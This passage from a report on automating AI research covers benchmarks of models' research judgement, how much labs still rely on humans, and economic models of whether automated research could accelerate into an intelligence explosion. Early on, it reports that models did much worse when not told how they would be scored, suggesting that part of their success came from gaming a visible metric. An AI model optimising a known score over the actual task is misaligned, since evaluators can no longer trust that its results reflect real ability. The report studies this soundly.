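Unlike most research, every *TasteVal* task comes with a quick and reliable score, so Jaffe and Sherburn reran four of the tasks without telling the models how they would be scored. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. The lower figures understate how the models compare with the experts, who could see the scores as they worked, and four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Still, one would expect a drop of about half if much of the models' success comes from making changes that raise a reliable score. None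 of the tasks required a model to decide which problem was worth solving.

### Predicting results and ranking experiments

Researchers do not need to run an experiment if they can confidently predict its result, so good predictions would let a laboratory do more research with the same chips. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small language models to predict which of two ideas from published papers had scored better on a benchmark, given the research goal. A laboratory could use such a model to shortlist ideas before committing computing power to them.

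Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a harder task. In 1,173 cases, the models had to predict the score of the next experiment in a *TasteVal* run from the run's history. Errors were measured relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Using the last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training is partly random. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If progress continues at the same rate, models will close 90 percent of it by October 2030 (confidence interval 2029 to 2031). This is slow compared with the three-month doubling in experiment design, which suggests that the models' advantage there comes more from reacting to results than from predicting them.

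*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) also let the models choose what to test. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five inexpensive experiments, gave the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked the five. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a small team. Separate agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

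Of the models' 415 experiments, the auditors and two further AI judges of novelty considered 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About two thirds of the experiments that ran built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5 percent opened a new direction. On one paper, the four strongest models all put the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or as a team.

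The agents' forecasts were only slightly better than guesswork. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for giving every experiment the average success rate from the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

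The agents' rankings were even less useful. An agent's top choice was also the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the agents mostly ranked their experiments in the order they had thought of them, and the first experiment an agent wrote down, which was frequently the most obvious of the five, was the auditors' favourite almost as often as its top choice.

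Kanke's study did not compare the agents with human researchers, who might not rank their own ideas any better. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so their ranking had no effect on which ideas were tested. If the result holds despite these limits, it matters most for a laboratory that is short of chips and can test only the top-ranked idea, because it will often miss the best one. A laboratory that can test all five ideas loses little from a poor ranking.

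### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Larger choices, such as which project to start, usually have to be based on a written proposal. In the best-known early study of such proposals, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University compared research ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with ideas from human experts. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a news summary of the study, reports that the model's proposals were competitive but that it was less good at evaluating them. Expert reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI's as more novel. Kanke recounts that this advantage disappeared when other researchers later carried out ideas from the study. The model is long out of date, but reviewers can still rate an idea as original when it would do no better in practice than a plainer one.

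In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with what researchers went on to do, instead of relying on reviewers' first impressions. They gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared the agents' more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in 2026. They compared the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, giving more weight to features that papers seldom share. The AI proposals resembled the 2026 papers only 18 percent as closely as those papers resembled one another. The proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely suggested the same approaches, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

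This test rewards proposals that resemble human papers, so an AI with exceptional foresight would also score badly. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Those that matched no human paper did worst, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that researchers had missed. However, the models tested, which include Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are well below the best available, and stronger models might do considerably better.

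Frontier models have also struggled to choose between finished proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score the proposals again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers clearly and confidently preferred one. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most models did little better than chance. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

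Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69 percent of them. These figures imply that it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question as posed. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but laboratories often have to choose between rival approaches to a problem they have already picked.

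The human judgments are not very reliable either. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. If experts disagree this much about which project is better, human taste is an imprecise guide for a laboratory, and an AI may not have to improve much to be as useful as a typical colleague.

Other tests suggest that models are poor critics. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models could spot unsound methods before anyone spent time and computing power on the research. Kanke describes the models as strongly biased toward approval. *TastyBench* (December 2025) found that leading models were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

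AI beats experts in *TasteVal* but barely beats chance in *TASTE*. Feedback may explain the difference. In *TasteVal*, a bad choice wastes an hour or two, and the next score reveals it. In *TASTE*, the model compares two plans once and sees no results. Current systems seem good at searching with feedback but rather poor at judging plans in advance. That would be enough to automate a large part of research on small models, where experiments are quick, but far fewer of the decisions about which long projects to back.

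### What the laboratories still leave to people

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to automate its own research, with an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that by the company's own measurements it had reached the first goal. It described progress toward the second as strong and kept the 2028 date.

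OpenAI defines the intern it aims to build as a system that can do clearly specified research work when people direct it, even work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system does not need to choose its own problems. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already said in July that he would pick the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*.

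The agents also still need help. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures the work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

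People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that the agents produce. This share probably understates the agents' influence, since recommending that a project be dropped takes far fewer words than writing the code for it. OpenAI's 2028 goal is a system that advances AI research itself, but the company describes that system as still working under human supervision.

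Outside evaluators have seen the same division of labour. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined agents at four leading laboratories in February and March 2026. Kanke reports that METR found no sign of a laboratory depending on agents to choose its research agenda or divide its budget. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

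Anthropic's more recent models have not changed this assessment much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published with its release in September, describes it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The same model beat the experts in *TasteVal*, which suggests that the test leaves out much of a researcher's job. The November card for Mythos 5.2 includes findings from METR (2026), which considered the model a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research and development.

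A company's assessment of its own models deserves some caution. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions about research automation from a small and poorly framed staff survey. It also said the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR later spent August to October inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR concluded that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

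## How automated research could speed itself up

Suppose AI systems become good enough to do all the research on AI software, and the laboratory running them gets no new chips. Each improvement then adds to the research effort behind the next one, but the next one is also harder to find. Economists have a standard model of these two effects, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI software, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends mainly on how much each improvement adds to research effort compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

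### The returns to software research

Let *A* stand for software efficiency and *R* for all the research effort so far. In its simplest form, the model is

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to software research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling effort quadruples efficiency, while at an *r* of 0.5, effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

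To double *A* again, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. A laboratory staffed by people has to meet this demand by hiring. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

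times as long as the one before.

At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but the supply of effort also doubles, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the second takes 27 days and the third 24. The total time never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.89), or about nine months, however many doublings there are, so without a ceiling, efficiency would grow without bound by then. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much effort as the last, so it takes 1.35 times as long and progress slows.

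| Gain in software efficiency | Time at *r* = 0.7 | Time at *r* = 1 | Time at *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 9.9 months | 5 months | 4.0 months |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 million times | 91 years | 20 months | 8.3 months |
| Unlimited | Never | Never | 9.2 months |

Steady exponential growth required a *k* above one in Fermi's pile, but here it requires only *r* = 1, and any higher *r* makes the growth rate itself rise. The first row shows that a process that eventually slows down can still start quickly. Even at *r* = 0.7, software would become 32 times more efficient in under ten months.

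Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41 percent. If *r*, which already accounts for this loss, is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the nine months become about eighteen. Duplication therefore slows an explosion but leaves the threshold at *r* = 1.

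### Estimating *r* from past progress

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how often software efficiency has doubled with how often research effort has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects evidence on efficiency from several fields. The computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023. It halved every 16 months for image recognition and every 4 months for programs that play Go. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, although cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins contributed. Eth and Davidson estimated that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every 6 months. They concluded that efficiency had probably doubled more often than research effort, which would put *r*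 above 1.

The estimate of *r* is uncertain. After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year, doubling about every 9.8 months, according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Dividing 9.8 months by the 8-month doubling time for training efficiency gives an *r* of 1.2. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the efficiency doubling time is 5 to 14 months, which alone puts *r* anywhere from 0.7 to 2.0, a range that covers both worked cases.

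Estimates of *r* also differ by field. Tadepalli lists published central estimates that include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a range of 1.2 to 1.9 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

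The two ends of that range differ greatly in how much software must improve before progress becomes ten times faster. In the simple model, this takes about seven doublings of software efficiency at *r* = 1.9, or about a 130-fold gain. At *r* = 1.2 it takes twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, and software might reach its limits before then.

### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, includes such limits. Its model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking in total. In the model, the supply of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges for its main inputs.

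The first is the initial speed-up, for which Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times the pace of software progress in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. These figures are far below 900 partly because experiments still need chips. Five AI researchers estimated that such systems would speed up AI progress overall by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all progress, so they translated this average into a tenfold speed-up for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Interviews for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, led to an estimate of 21-fold.

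Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* from historical data, adjusted for the limited supply of computing and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating after the initial jump at about 60 percent, because they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale and 58 percent of the range on that scale lies above 1.

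The last main input is how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimate that the first such AI could become about 10,000 times more efficient to train before it learned as efficiently as a person. They had to guess at the gains beyond that from better data and learning methods, and settled on a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). At the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year, this is 6 to 16 years of progress.

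In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls by an equal step with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away (about 33 doublings), *r* drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress would accelerate only until software was roughly 45 times more efficient, and then start to slow. They say the assumption of equal steps could be too aggressive or too conservative.

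Their results appear below next to a simpler calculation, which uses the same range for the initial speed-up but assumes a constant pace, with no feedback or ceiling. Because software accounts for half of past progress, software would have to improve six times as fast to fit three years of overall progress into one.

| Progress achieved by software alone | Forethought's model | Initial speed-up only |
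|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within 1 year | About 60% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within 1 year | About 20% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within 4 months | About 40% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within 4 months | About 10% | 0% |

Over a year, the feedback loop barely changes the odds, because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. The one-year forecasts therefore depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Over four months, however, the loop nearly doubles the chance of three years' progress, and without it there is no chance of ten years' progress. Three years separated GPT-2, an early language model that wrote mostly rambling text, from ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden consider the exercise a rough calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

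### Poor data and the case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that existing data could determine *r* at all. They had produced the estimates above for vision and language models, so they were partly criticizing their own work.

Nobody has a good record of research effort. Ho and Whitfill first counted published papers, but a count of papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. The transformer, for example, relies on shortcuts between network layers, an idea that came from computer vision. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing, which leaves out the academic research that the company draws on. If academic effort grew more slowly, including it would raise *r*. For language models, the paper count gives an *r* of 1.89, while the growth rates they used for OpenAI imply about 0.96,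 so the choice of measure alone moves the estimate across the threshold.

The data on results are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth, so they had to assume that progress had been steady, although models that reason step by step may have sped it up. They also doubted the model itself, which Jones designed for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude. The model also assumes that more copies of an AI can make up for a lack of ability, but even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would probably not discover much.

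They proposed experiments to replace some of these assumptions:

- Train models with old and new algorithms and old and new data, to find out how much progress came from data alone. If most of it did, an explosion driven by better algorithms would look less likely.
- Give researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and compare what they discover.
- Test whether methods found on small models still work on much larger ones.

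The last experiment may need training runs that only the richest companies can afford, and Ho and Whitfill did not expect experiments to end the debate. Their criticism gives reason to doubt any confident claim about which side of the threshold AI research is on, though not the threshold itself.

### How long each round takes

The standard model also assumes that every small gain takes effect immediately. In practice, a laboratory improves its AI in rounds, and a better training method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the effect of these delays in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he calls the length of one round the generation time.

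When *r* = 1.2, how often the laboratory installs its improvements makes a large difference. In the continuous model, efficiency is almost 30 billion times its starting level after nine months and about to become infinite. If the laboratory instead installs improvements once a month, with everything else the same, efficiency grows about 780-fold in nine months and more than 40,000-fold in a year. That is still extraordinarily fast, and the growth rate keeps rising, but the gain in any month is finite.

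Ord proves that this holds generally. Growth can become vertical, reaching infinity at a finite date, only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before that date, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, and the faster machines complete each later doubling in half the time of the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the second round instead takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit and growth never becomes vertical. If rounds have a minimum length, vertical growth is impossible, however much each round achieves.

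Some rounds can be very short. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Better training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through phases:

1. People do the research, and progress is exponential.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs.
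3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. AI approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

A hard takeoff does not require vertical growth. Ord points out that AI that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of human progress every year without changing the shape of the growth curve. In his more general model, returns above 1 over some period are only limited evidence that an explosion is under way, because an explosion depends on how the process behaves over its whole course. He suggests that laboratories could be required to report their generation times.

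Ord also shows that growth can look different on different scales. The ratings of chess programs have risen in roughly a straight line, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Anyone who claims that AI is improving ever faster therefore needs to specify the scale.

A related limit is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. In the standard model, enough of them can make progress arbitrarily fast. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them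 work in parallel. Trammell therefore treats the ability to divide up research as a technology that has to improve too:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb further.

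In this model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. Nobody has measured how fast the technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and watching for the point where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Current systems may reach that point early, since nine agents without assigned directions in Anthropic's weak-supervision project soon settled on a few similar approaches. AI agents have advantages over people because they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time gain.

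### Cheaper AI and better AI

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that enough weak researchers could replace a strong one, because that would mean some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

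A self-sustaining explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed of research, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and the lower of the two determines whether the explosion sustains itself.

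Tadepalli estimated the returns to capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculated that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. If people do 10 percent of the research, one doubling cuts their share to 4 percent and the next to 1.6 percent. After removing the part of this trend that came from more computing, Tadepalli put the returns to capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

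The returns for efficiency are much closer to the threshold of 1. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49 percent of them had both kinds of returns above 1. Tadepalli warns against reading that percentage as the probability of an explosion.

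The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. The growth estimates behind Tadepalli's figure range from 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs combined.

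The capability estimate may be too high because it assumes that AI learns tasks in order of length, so a system that can do a day's work can also do any task that takes an hour. Research taste does not fit this pattern well. An expert can compare two proposals far more quickly than anyone could carry them out, yet the best model in *TASTE* did only modestly better than chance at such comparisons. If a few such short tasks remain hard to automate, the human share of the work could stop shrinking long before AI's time horizon levels off.

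Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing that experiments need. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as just a more efficient AI, so it excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. The model also never reaches full automation, which is where Forethought starts, so it describes the period leading up to that point.

### Several loops at once

AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more chips. Each of these is a feedback loop. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The two chip loops depend on chip factories, so they add little to the chance of acceleration within months.

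Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth can also do so together. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the effects along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths together. Suppose that 1 percent better software makes AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable AI speeds up software discoveries by 0.8 percent. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Existing software also affects discovery directly, partly by using up the easy ideas, which might add 0.3. The total of 0.7 is below 1, so software growth would slow without more chips or staff. If AI-funded chips added another loop with a strength of 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

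Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of industries in which research in one helps research in others. They find that growth becomes explosive if technological feedback loops, together with the higher output that funds more research, outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI cannot yet do did not change this result, provided automation advanced quickly enough.

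This weakens the case that a software *r* below 1 settles the question. It is less relevant to a hard takeoff, because a loop that runs through other industries has to wait for them to invest and build. Ord's argument about the length of each round applies even more strongly to such a loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more staff or computing power if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore still too weak to sustain itself, although they see evidence that it is getting stronger.

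Better scores might also overstate the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, such as making a given training program run faster, from the broad ability that the rest of the economy needs. An AI could improve rapidly in narrow ability and much less in broad ability. It could also become excellent at some kinds of software improvement and remain poor at others, which would slow the loop. To measure the loop's strength more directly, they want AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

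## Limits on the speed-up: computing power, experiments and training time

Most of the growth models in the previous section treat research effort as a single quantity, but a laboratory combines labour, the thinking and coding that people or AI systems do, with research compute. Automation could multiply the labour within weeks, while new chips take much longer. A takeoff driven by software alone is therefore possible only if extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

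### How labour and computing power combine

The simplest formula multiplies the two inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55 when the chips stay the same, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress. Research that ran twenty times faster, enough to fit ten years of progress into six months, would need about 230 times the labour. The formula sets no upper limit on the pace of research, given enough labour.

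The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how readily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. The two inputs are good substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of innovation however much labour the laboratory adds.

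Economists use a more general formula that allows any elasticity *σ*. With equal weights on the two inputs, and both starting at 1, it is

pace = (½ × labour^*ρ* + ½ × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1. Ten times the labour then gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the progress, and no amount of labour can more than double progress. Amdahl's law gives the same figures for a project in which AI speeds up half the work.

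| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the results differ by a factor of less than three, so the elasticity is hard to infer from the early effects of AI assistance. They range from 2 to 330 with a thousand times the labour. A twentyfold speed-up is possible only if the elasticity is above about 0.81.

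AI labour also uses chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. If a laboratory had one pool of chips and Greenblatt's exponents were right, it would do best to spend 55 percent on AI researchers and 45 percent on their experiments.

### What company spending suggests

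Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the elasticity changes the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware:

- Above 1, the condition is the one in "How automated research could speed itself up", that *r* exceeds 1.
- At exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's exponent, which is 1.8 with Greenblatt's figure.
- Below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. Even a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

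A threshold of 1.8 is higher than most estimates of *r*. But Forethought's median of 1.2 is already adjusted for limited computing power, so it should not be compared with 1.8.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, computing and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wanted. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so the size of the shift towards chips indicates how well computing can replace researchers. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two very good substitutes.

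A second version of the calculation reversed this finding. As models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them, so Whitfill and Wu replaced the raw amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Although chips had become cheaper, the cost of these experiments had risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as one would expect if researchers could not substitute for it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

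The second version has a sounder rationale, because adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the first estimate if that estimate was right. But its data are worse, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The elasticity would be biased if the true ratio changed over the years, but not if it was constant at a value other than one third.

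Whitfill and Wu also co-authored that later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. As a cheap first step towards better evidence, it proposes asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone does this, a forecaster can choose almost any elasticity. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed for simplicity that algorithmic progress depends on experimental computing alone, so adding even a million AI researchers would not speed up progress in their model.

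### Fewer, smaller and better experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that a laboratory with abundant labour would change how it uses its chips. He starts from estimates for other industries, which imply that unlimited labour would speed up production by between 2 and 100 times. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which implies a maximum speed-up of around six times. Davidson finds any maximum below ten implausible for AI, because very capable researchers could run smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. They could also stop failing experiments early and optimise every piece of software involved.

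The industrial studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers were asked to imagine that everyone in their field was as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster.

Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, and that compute matters only as a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that greater efficiency does not allow more of these because the largest models grow too. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply over the previous ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero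 but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have hidden the bottleneck's effect.

Small experiments may also fail to reveal the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that training efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If many improvements help only at large scale, researchers will not find them through small tests, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not make full use of them anyway. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers found methods suited to large models because their employers kept buying more chips. AI researchers limited to fixed hardware might look for different methods and find them.

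*TasteVal* provides a direct but small-scale measure of the gains from better experiment design. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with 2.3 times less chip time. If a laboratory made the same saving on all its experiments, the effect would be the same as having 2.3 times as much research compute. By Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be about 45 percent faster, which is useful but far from a takeoff.

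Davidson's best guess is that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is between about 0.83 and 1. He considers the difference between those values small in the early stages, but with a thousand times the labour, the speed-up is tenfold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1. After allowing for the compute bottleneck, he put the chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year at 10 to 40 percent.

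### The time needed to retrain

A full training run takes weeks or months, which delays each round of improvement. Ord showed that a minimum length for each round rules out growth that becomes infinite in a finite time, but growth could still be very fast. Better software can shorten the runs, but the model then improves less than it would if the runs stayed the same length.

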